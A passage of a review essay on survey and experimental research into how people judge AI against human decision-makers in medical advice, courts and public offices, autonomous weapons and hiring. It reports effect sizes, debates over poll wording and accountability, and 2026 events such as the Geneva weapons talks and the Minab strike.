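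The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were more reluctant to follow AI instead of a human when the diagnosis was good news, meaning that their symptoms needed no medical care, than when it was worrying. Anxiety about health strengthened the effect. A program that overlooks individual details could err in either direction, but a false all-clear can leave a serious illness untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another examination. So some of what looks like a demand for individual treatment may be ordinary caution about dangerous mistakes.

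### Why people consult chatbots anyway

Despite this reluctance, many people privately use chatbots for health advice. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that people use them to diagnose themselves and learn more about their lab results, among other things, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. Half of Verasight's respondents, however, would trust only a human to interpret lab results. The two surveys questioned different people, so they don't prove that anyone holds both positions, but some people probably do.

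People can find a chatbot helpful without trusting it much. In a survey by West Health and Gallup, only 4 per cent strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and Digital Health Insights reports that another 29 per cent trusted it somewhat. Digital Health Insights also cites a Pew finding that 48 per cent of users thought the tools convenient, while 18 per cent thought them highly accurate.

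Gallup describes AI as something patients consult before or after seeing a provider. The chatbot advises and the patient decides, which resembles the arrangement most of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred, in which a doctor decides with a machine's advice. The patient also knows that a machine is involved, and *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of Americans want their doctors to be open about this. Users can also describe their circumstances at whatever length they like, so a chatbot may feel less likely to treat them as an average case, though this is conjecture.

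The Ohio State poll is harder to reconcile with a demand for clinical oversight. Only 42 per cent of respondents were open to AI in their care, but 51 per cent had used it for an important health decision without consulting a professional. Some of them may have trusted their own judgement to supervise the AI. Others may have had no doctor to ask, or none they could see soon enough. Respondents may have been comparing AI with a doctor when they answered the poll, but someone who falls ill on a Sunday night may have to choose between using AI and waiting until Monday.

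## Courts and public offices: what makes a procedure feel fair

How fair a process feels matters more in courts and public offices than it does for medical advice. A patient can ignore a chatbot's advice, but someone who asks a court for bail or a council for a daycare place has to accept the answer or appeal, and usually can't choose who decides. The traffic defendants Tyler studied wanted a say, neutral rules and respectful treatment. Other research on perceived fairness also identifies two more factors, which are being given reasons for the decision and having one's own circumstances considered, not only the category one falls into.

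Some of these criteria seem easy for a program to meet, since it can apply the same rule to everyone and print reasons for thousands of decisions. It is less obvious that a program can listen to people or treat them with respect. Psychologists mostly set that question aside and study perceived legitimacy, asking whether the people affected feel heard and respected.

### A chance to speak

People could value having a say in a decision because they hope to influence the result, or because being asked shows that the authority takes them seriously. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) separated these two explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They gave students a task with a performance target. Some students could comment on the target before the experimenter set it, some could comment only after hearing that it was fixed, and some had no say. Those who commented beforehand found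 the procedure fairest, but those who commented when it was too late to change the target still found it fairer than those who had no say did.

A program that took people's arguments into account would satisfy them if they only wanted influence, but if they also want recognition, it may matter who is listening. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, point to research suggesting that a machine might do better than one would expect, because people are polite to computers without believing that computers deserve it. For example, they rate a computer more gently when that computer itself asks for the rating.

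A token invitation to speak does not always make a procedure feel fair, even when the listener is human. People have to feel heard, and Chen and colleagues cite a study by Avery and Quiñones in which speaking up made a procedure feel less fair when people had little chance of influencing the result.

### An experiment with robot judges

To test whether a hearing before a machine makes a procedure feel fairer, Chen and colleagues told Americans about three cases that John Smith, a 25-year-old, loses. In the first, an arbitrator denies him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he thinks arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and the court refuses him bail. In the third, he robs a bank, a frightened teller dies of a heart attack, and he receives the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter.

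Chance determined three other features:

- **The decider.** Either a human or an algorithm decided, and the text presented both as highly competent. In the bail case, for instance, both could predict the relevant risks very accurately.
- **The hearing.** John either presented his case in person or had no chance to. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and respondents read that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions.
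- **Interpretability.** Either anyone could follow the reasoning through a flowchart and work out how a different fact would have changed the result, or the process was too complex to describe simply.

Each person read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. In the first study, with 1,710 people, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The averages for each case follow from the regression estimates:

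| Case | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The gap ranges from about a third of a point for the camera to just over half a point for the prison sentence, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that people minded the machine no more when John faced ten years in prison than when $2,500 was at stake. That conclusion is a little too strong, because with roughly 550 people per case, the study could have missed a real difference of several tenths of a point.

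Fairness ratings depended more on the kind of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Respondents rated an algorithm that sent John to prison for fifteen years as fairer than a human who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues wonder whether people distrust private arbitration. Respondents may also have thought that John deserved the refund more than he deserved a lighter sentence.

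The second study used only the bail case, with 5,086 people, and found that they rated human judges 0.58 points fairer than algorithms. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30, much as in the first study. Both helped algorithms as well as humans, so people saw some value in a hearing even before a machine. The two gains together roughly equal the human judge's advantage, so respondents rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

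The gap in perceived fairness between a human and an algorithm did not shrink when both held a hearing. The hearing helped the human slightly more (0.36 points against 0.23), though that difference too could be due to chance. A court that already hears defendants and explains its decisions would still seem less fair if it switched to an algorithm. Using hearings to offset an algorithm's disadvantage is more promising for an office that now decides from the file because it can't afford hearings, if a machine could hold them cheaply. The experiment did not test judges who only consult an algorithm, which is the more common arrangement in American courts.

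### Why the human judge had the advantage

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the decider was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to argue his case. They estimated how much of the gap in the second study each belief explained. Accuracy accounted for 29 per cent, thoroughness for 27, understanding for 12 and voice for only 2. People apparently preferred the human judge mainly because they expected better decisions, even though they had read that both deciders were very accurate.

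If that is right, evidence that algorithms decide better could eventually close the gap, at least where people can check which decisions were correct. But this explanation rests on a mediation analysis, which is open to the same doubts as Bigman and Gray's, although Chen and colleagues adjusted for people's general trust in legal authorities.

Their grouping of the beliefs is also debatable. They count accuracy and thoroughness as "hard" factors, and understanding and voice as "soft", distinctively human ones. In the bail case, John was his family's only earner. A respondent who expected the algorithm to overlook this would have given it a low score for thoroughness, but that score would reflect a worry about individual consideration, which is arguably a "soft" factor.

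A German survey avoids some of these problems because respondents described their concerns in their own words. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) had 488 people read about a court case between a tenant and a landlord that an AI tool settles without a human judge. Respondents most often named the risk that the AI would make errors, which agrees with Chen and colleagues. But the lack of a human element came second, so the small shares for understanding and voice may understate how much people care about them. One respondent wrote that AI "cannot fully grasp the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict".

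Little of this was outright rejection. Respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that the benefits of such AI mediation outweighed the risks, with an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. The main attractions were savings in time and money, and some people mentioned the relief of not having to face a judge.

### Reasons for a refusal

The flowchart in John's case showed how the decision procedure worked but not why he had lost. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested reasons that explain the outcome. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusal letters. The letters were to an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne who wanted to move to a centre in Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate in business psychology who wanted to enter a master's programme in psychology.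 Some respondents saw letters signed by a human, while others saw letters stating that the decision was entirely automated.

The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the barest version told the mother only that she had no place. A second added that the office had followed the "applicable regulations", without saying what they were. A third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The last two versions also applied this rule to her. One explained that the centres she had chosen were full. The other gave a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

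Respondents rated the fairness of both the decision and the treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two, so their measure is not purely one of procedural fairness. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a letter that gave none:

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
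| Rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When the letter gave no reasons, people rated the automated decisions 0.58 points below the human ones. The gap fell to 0.21 points when the letter explained what would have changed the result, and to 0.17 when it gave the cause. For university admission, the gap fell to less than a tenth of a point. In the daycare case, it shrank but remained.

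So individual reasons, unlike John's hearing, helped the machine more than the human, and they therefore narrow the gap even if human officials explain themselves equally well. Readers may assume that an official who signs a letter has looked at the file, and may need more convincing that a program has taken it into account. Henning and Langenbach did not test that explanation, but it fits their respondents' preferences, since stating the general rule alone helped the automated letters much less than applying the rule to the case.

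Mentioning "applicable regulations" raised ratings for both humans and machines without giving anyone information they could use, which is a reason for caution about all such results. MacCoun described this problem as a double-edged sword. Chen and colleagues have the same worry about long hearings that never change the result and soothing explanations that are untrue.

Giving true individual reasons can be difficult. Henning and Langenbach note that many machine-learning systems work from correlations and can't identify causes. Describing what would have changed the result is more practical, but it is little use to somebody who can't change the fact in question. These cases were also simple, because a full daycare centre is easy to explain. A sentence for manslaughter involves much more discretion, and reasons may do less there to make a machine's decision feel fair. Some jurisdictions,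 including Germany under its administrative procedure law, exempt automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons. If these results hold outside experiments, such exemptions remove reasons where they would do the most to make a decision feel fair.

### Feeling reduced to a number

Employees have made the complaint about individual consideration most clearly. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, argue that people see algorithms as reductive in two ways. People think an algorithm turns personal qualities into numbers and then assesses each fact without regard to the others. This worry resembles uniqueness neglect in medicine, but a person can have it without thinking their own case is unusual.

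In the first experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. They rated the procedure 4.92 out of 7 for fairness when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. Respondents thought the algorithm took more factors into account than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0 on average) but gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential. Adding data to a system might therefore do little to make it seem fairer if people think it is the wrong kind of data.

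Newman and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. The employees read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Half the versions used an algorithm and half used a human team, and the decisions were based either on qualities such as leadership or on figures such as hours worked. Employees rated the team 3.52 for fairness and the algorithm 3.35, a much smaller gap than in the first experiment. The choice of criteria made a somewhat bigger difference, with ratings of 3.58 for personal qualities and 3.30 for figures. People evidently object partly to being measured, even when human managers do it.

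The gap persisted even when employees could explain their performance. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded a video to explain their achievements and put their figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm evaluated the video along with the same data. The students rated the algorithm less fair than the manager (3.87 against 4.35) and agreed more strongly that its review would reduce them to a number. This matches the result for John's hearing, which made the algorithm seem fairer, but still less fair than the human.

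Newman and colleagues suspect that a procedure that ignores relevant facts about a person will also feel disrespectful. In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that people see bias in algorithmic evaluations at work, but they argue that a further crucial risk is that people find these evaluations lacking in respect and dignity. An employer could then remove all bias from its software and still face this objection. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* similarly links algorithmic evaluation to job satisfaction mainly through a feeling of dehumanisation, not through workload. That study is correlational, so unhappy employees may just describe every part of their workplace as dehumanising.

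A program can easily be made to address everyone politely, but it is harder to say whether that politeness would feel like respect. Neither John's hearing nor the video review tested this, since both changed the information the machine had about the person and not how it treated them.

### Where machines seem fairer

Neutrality should be the part of a fair procedure that machines provide best. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that computers might make the law look more impartial, because people suspect judges of prejudice and class bias. Some evidence supports him. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement, at least under certain conditions.

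Henning and Langenbach's own experiment also included university admissions, and people favoured the human unless the letter gave individual reasons. So the type of decision can't be the whole explanation. A common proposal is that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and resist them for subjective ones. *Perceived fairness of algorithmic decision-making and university teachers’ job burnout* classes the evaluation of teaching as subjective because it depends heavily on context. The distinction probably helps explain people's preferences, but whether John's lens had a smudge was a question of fact, and people still preferred the human arbitrator.

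Both AI systems and human decision-makers can be opaque, and people sometimes see the AI as the more transparent of the two. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students rated AI graders as fairer than teachers. The researchers attribute this to the students' belief that AI grading was more transparent.

What a person stands to gain from discretion also matters. *Consumer Preference for Algorithmic vs. Human Evaluation* (2024) reports experiments on applications for loans and rental homes. People with strong applications leaned more towards an algorithm because they wanted consistency more than flexibility. Someone with a poor credit record may need a sympathetic official who will bend a rule, but an excellent record makes that largely unnecessary.

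This may be one reason the human did so well in the other experiments, since John lost every case and all the German letters were refusals. It can't be the only reason, because in Newman and colleagues' first experiment the objection to the algorithm was not detectably weaker for promotions than for layoffs, and a worker who has been promoted has no obvious need for mercy.

People who expect bad treatment from humans may have the most to gain from a machine. Sugitani, Togawa and Motoki (2025) report the preference described in their title, *Socially excluded employees prefer algorithmic evaluation to human assessment*. An employee whose colleagues shun them loses little when a program replaces the manager's impressions. Expecting bad treatment from humans may also contribute to differences between racial groups.

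Kieslich and colleagues found that respondents' opinion of the German legal system made no detectable difference to their willingness to accept the risks of an AI mediator. Respondents who thought AI recommendations fair were more willing to accept those risks. Respondents also named neutrality as a benefit less often than saving time and money. Distrust of a particular boss may make a machine attractive in a way that general distrust of judges does not, perhaps because people who doubt the courts also doubt the software the courts would buy.

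## Decisions to kill: responsibility and dignity

Unlike a defendant refused bail by an algorithm, someone killed by a weapon can't appeal. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once launched. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source, and the people who launched it can't call it off once it has found a target. With an ordinary armed drone, a remote pilot picks the target. Bigman and Gray's respondents thought it less appropriate for a machine than for a human to decide on a drone strike. Pollsters have been asking the wider public about autonomous weapons since at least 2013.

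### How the question changes the answer

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite opinion polls. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports a 28-country poll commissioned by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons. On average, 61 per cent of the 20,505 respondents opposed using them in war, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent had no opinion. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, majorities opposed them even in the countries most active in developing them, including Russia (58 per cent), the United States (55 per cent) and Israel (53 per cent).

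The question, which Human Rights Watch (2021) reproduced, mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that attack without human intervention, but didn't specify what an army would use instead. As Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, answers to questions like this may partly reflect pacifism, since someone who opposes all bombing also opposes bombing by robots.

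Mentioning a rival can increase support for AI weapons. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing "AI-enabled weapons", a looser term that can include weapons under human control. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 per cent were opposed and 39 per cent in favour, but support rose to 53 per cent when the question supposed that another country was already working on them.

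A newer survey shows how much wording matters within a single questionnaire. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had 1,000 people questioned in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). They also used a 7-point scale to say how far they agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The table gives averages for six of the countries:

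| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide about life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The system that killed without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, yet on average they rated a machine that makes them as slightly more appropriate than not. This may be partly because many respondents felt unable to judge the weapon (779 Americans rated it, while 928 answered the question of principle). The item also described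 a defensive system attacking enemy units and mentioned no risk to civilians. Jungherr and his colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

Principled opposition predicted lower ratings for the autonomous weapon, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army needs to have it. This explanation would fit the Gallup result, although their survey can't confirm it.

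### Whether context corrupts the answer or completes it

Political scientists had argued about such shifts ten years earlier. Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) describes how Michael Horowitz followed up her survey with an experiment in which some respondents read about circumstances that favoured the weapons, such as protecting soldiers. Opposition weakened substantially when the weapons offered more military benefit than the alternatives. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports a talk in which Horowitz said that moral qualms went away once people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

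Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that all of Horowitz's scenarios except the baseline favoured the weapons. She wrote that if she had described robots slaughtering civilians and then reported higher opposition, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. She thought researchers should ask a plain question and learn about context from the reasons people give.

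The dispute matters outside political science because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Supporters of a ban argue that using autonomous weapons against the public's wishes would violate the clause. That argument is weaker if most of the opposition disappears when an enemy has the weapons.

Carpenter is right that one-sided scenarios can't show what people would think after hearing both sides. But a plain question isn't neutral either, because respondents have to guess how well the weapon works. More recent work gives each of them some support. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two surveys of Americans to sort opponents by their reasons. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

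### When the machine is less likely to hit civilians

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested that dependence. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send either a drone whose remote pilot chooses the targets or one whose computer program chooses them. Respondents read that either drone could mistake civilians for insurgents, and then said which they preferred.

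Some respondents read nothing more about the risk. Others learned that earlier operations had shown the risk to be equal, modestly higher with the piloted drone, or much higher with it. The first share below is the published figure, and the other three follow approximately from the odds ratios:

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
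| Equal | about 13% |
| Modestly higher with the pilot | about 60% |
| Much higher with the pilot | about 65% |

A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to persuade most people. Increasing it had little further effect, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. About a third still chose the pilot when that meant a much greater risk to civilians.

In a separate survey, 300 people who had read nothing about the relative risk estimated the chance of misidentification at, on average, around 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. This supports Horowitz's suspicion that people answering a plain question are partly judging competence. Competence can't be the whole explanation, because most people still wanted the pilot when the risks were equal. But respondents had to choose one drone or the other, so a very slight preference for a human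 counted as much as a strong one. The large shift in the next row suggests that many people's preference was slight.

The scenario used insurgents as targets, and Americans might be unusually willing to let a robot kill people they regard as terrorists. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, addressed this with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk changed opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

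### Blame for the same choice

Approving of a weapon beforehand is different from judging what it has done. Most research on blame uses civilian dilemmas, and one of the clearest comparisons is set in a coal mine. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues described a train without brakes that will kill four miners unless somebody switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one. The decision-maker is either a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI. In the first of their three experiments, 633 people read what the decision-maker did and rated on a slider how much blame it deserved.

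People blamed the human more for switching the train and the robot more for not switching it, the reversal that Bonnefon and colleagues describe. The pattern appeared with a mechanical-looking robot but not with a humanoid one. The same laboratory found that it could also disappear when the story's wording emphasised the plight of the potential victims.

If the pattern carries over to war, people may forgive a machine more readily than a soldier for a strike that kills one bystander to save several others, and may blame it more for holding fire. That would weaken the public pressure on armies to build cautious machines. Applying the mine result to war is very uncertain, though, because the repairman isn't fighting an enemy or following orders.

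*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) studied the military case more directly, with three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its human operator when a mistake killed civilians. Blaming the operator less is reasonable if the operator had less control. But it also means an army could reduce the blame on its own personnel by automating more of the decision, which is close to what philosophers had feared.

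### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender, although nobody programmed or ordered it to. It seems unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for something they could neither foresee nor control. The machine can't be blamed either, because it lacks moral agency. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, so if nobody can be, using the weapon is wrong, however accurate it is.

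One reply is that programmers remain responsible for choosing how the weapon works, and commanders for choosing when to launch it. The law can hold them to account if they disregard the rules of war. Marcus Schulzke, whom Rosendorf and colleagues cite, adds that armies already share responsibility in this way, since leaders higher up the chain of command constrain what individual soldiers do. Other critics doubt the premise that a just war requires somebody to be accountable for every battlefield death.

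Schulzke's reply works well for a commander who launches an untested weapon over a crowded town. It is less convincing when everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something nobody expected. A government could make the commander liable anyway, which would give victims' families someone to pursue and commanders a reason for caution, but the commander still wouldn't deserve blame. So whether the gap can be closed depends largely on whether the aim is to find someone to bear the costs or someone who deserves the blame.

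Many people seem to share this worry without acting on it. In the Ipsos poll, about 53 per cent of opponents agreed that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf and colleagues found that 57 per cent thought it harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths when the drone was autonomous, yet these people were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, some respondents in the equal-risk condition also read that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing, but this did not detectably raise support for the autonomous drone. The assurance may have been too weak, or respondents may have doubted that armies punish anyone for drone strikes of either kind.

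### The dignity argument

Another view is that an autonomous weapon can wrong the people it kills even when it is clear who is responsible. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and Christof Heyns, in a 2013 report as the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, objected to leaving the decision to something that can't understand the value of a life. On this argument, the target is a data point to a machine. A soldier can look at the person in front of him and decide not to fire, but someone facing a machine has nobody to appeal to. Better sensors would not resolve the objection, because it concerns how the decision is made, not how often it is mistaken.

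Critics answer that it may not matter to the victim whether a human or a machine does the killing, and that human soldiers often deliberate far less than proponents of the argument imagine. Some call the concept of dignity too vague to settle anything. Others accept that something is lost but think that sparing civilians matters more.

Artillery also poses a difficulty for the argument. A gunner who shells a position several miles away doesn't see the people there or give them a chance to plead, yet few would say that this alone makes shelling an affront to dignity. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least knows what killing means, but their argument then depends more on the killer's state of mind and less on the lost chance of mercy.

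Public opinion gives the dignity argument only modest support. Two-thirds of opponents in the Ipsos poll said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", but that objection may not be about dignity. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill than for a remote pilot, while 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. Some respondents who chose the piloted drone wrote that killing should be done "by human hands" or that computers have no compassion. These findings do not bear on whether Asaro and Heyns are right, because their claim is about normative legitimacy.

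Rosendorf and colleagues also measured concern for dignity in a follow-up with 836 of their original respondents, partly by asking about a machine that executes prisoners. Respondents who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But overall, they seemed willing to set that concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians.

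### Geneva and Minab

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

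About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a senior United Nations official calling the outcome a "significant achievement" and Stop Killer Robots calling it a "watered-down mandate". Majorities in the United States, Russia and Israel had told Ipsos they opposed the weapons, so public opposition there has evidently not been strong enough to bind their governments.

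During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. These were the year's most discussed civilian deaths involving military AI, though the strike may not have involved an autonomous weapon. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that, citing American officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

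Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Even if a human did make the final decision, that doesn't establish how closely anyone examined this target. The rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that human review was nominal, because many people may have worked on the targets at once and some of the checking may have happened earlier.

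If a person approved the strike, it was not carried out by an autonomous weapon as usually defined. It would instead be a case of AI identifying targets for air strikes, a use that Americans in the nine-country survey rated 4.85 out of 7 for appropriateness. Interviewing for that survey ended two days after the war began, so the ratings can't show whether Minab changed anyone's mind.

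## How much accuracy people will give up for a human

Most people in Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment gave up the human pilot for a modest gain in accuracy, but this doesn't explain why people want a human at all. They may expect a human to make fewer errors, in which case proof that a machine makes fewer should end the demand. Or they may value human decision-making for its own sake and accept some extra errors to get it. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary who decides independently of how often the decisions are wrong.

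Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, did this with 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Three-quarters of them said that an AI had evaluated them before. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one in each pair that they would rather be evaluated by. Chance set six features of every system:

- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants the AI has let through, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions
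- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10, 20 or 30 per cent
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether they can appeal, meaning that a human reviews the rejection
- whether an independent auditor checks the system for bias

The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system:

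| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation on request | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Taken together, the two arrangements with a human added 27.2 points, so putting a human in charge mattered about as much as wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants.

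### Whether people value appeals only for correcting errors

If people want a right to appeal only because it can reverse a mistaken rejection, they should value it more when the system makes more errors. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the system wrongly rejects 30 out of 100 qualified applicants, compared with 10 at an error rate of 10 per cent. But if people value an appeal at least partly as a sign that the employer takes them seriously, its value to them need not depend on the error rate.

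The second explanation predicts no change, which is hard to test because a study can miss a change simply by being too small. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they set 5 percentage points as the largest change they would call negligible. They then estimated how much the value of an appeal changed between the lowest and highest error rates. They would call the value steady only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for that change lay between −5 and +5 percentage points.

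An appeal added 15.0 points when the error rate was 10 per cent, and this effect rose by only 0.1 points across the range of error rates. The interval for that change ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points, so the appeal would also have passed with a limit of 3 points. The bias audit and the option of a human evaluation from the start passed too.

Human involvement did not matter more to respondents when the AI made more errors. It added about 29 points at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent but only 24 at 30 per cent. The error-correction explanation predicts a rise, not a fall. However, the fall was no longer statistically significant under a different statistical model, and Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people want a human less when errors are common. Comparing two roles for the human is more informative. A human who receives suggestions can see the applications that the AI would reject,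 while a human who takes over after screening cannot. Someone who wanted the human to catch the AI's mistakes should prefer the first role more strongly as mistakes become more common. Respondents did prefer it, but by about 3 points whatever the error rate.

This is good evidence that people don't value these rights purely as a way of fixing mistakes, but weaker evidence that they value them for their own sake. Respondents may have assumed that a company with a bad screening system would also handle appeals badly, so that more people would need to appeal but each would be less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues did not tell them how often appeals succeed. The experiment also left out the time and effort that a real appeal takes.

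### An accurate machine against an error-prone human

Respondents could, for example, see the following pair of systems. In System A, the AI decides alone, wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants and gives no explanation. In System B, a human decides after receiving the AI's suggestions, the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants, and applicants get an explanation. The two systems are otherwise the same.

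If the effects are additive, System B gains 28.7 points for the human, loses 28.5 for the extra errors and gains 12.8 for the explanation. With that net gain of 13 points, about 63 people in 100 would choose it over System A, even though it rejects three times as many qualified applicants. Without the explanation, the two systems would roughly tie.

Wang and colleagues warn against using their results to calculate how much error people would accept in exchange for a human decision-maker, because the effects are averages and "not marginal rates of substitution", the rates at which a person would swap one thing for another. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered support for a system by about 1.4 points, which seems to imply that people would accept 19 percentage points of error to have a human decide. However, if half the applicants always chose the human and the other half always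 chose the lower error rate, both features would show large effects even though nobody had traded one for the other.

The respondents were probably less divided than that. About 77 per cent chose systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one, and individuals differed only slightly more than chance would produce if they all had the same preference. This check is rough because each person made only eight choices. The experiment also held the error rate fixed whoever decided, but involving a real human may change it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human intervention made decisions less accurate.

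### Two groups behind a small average

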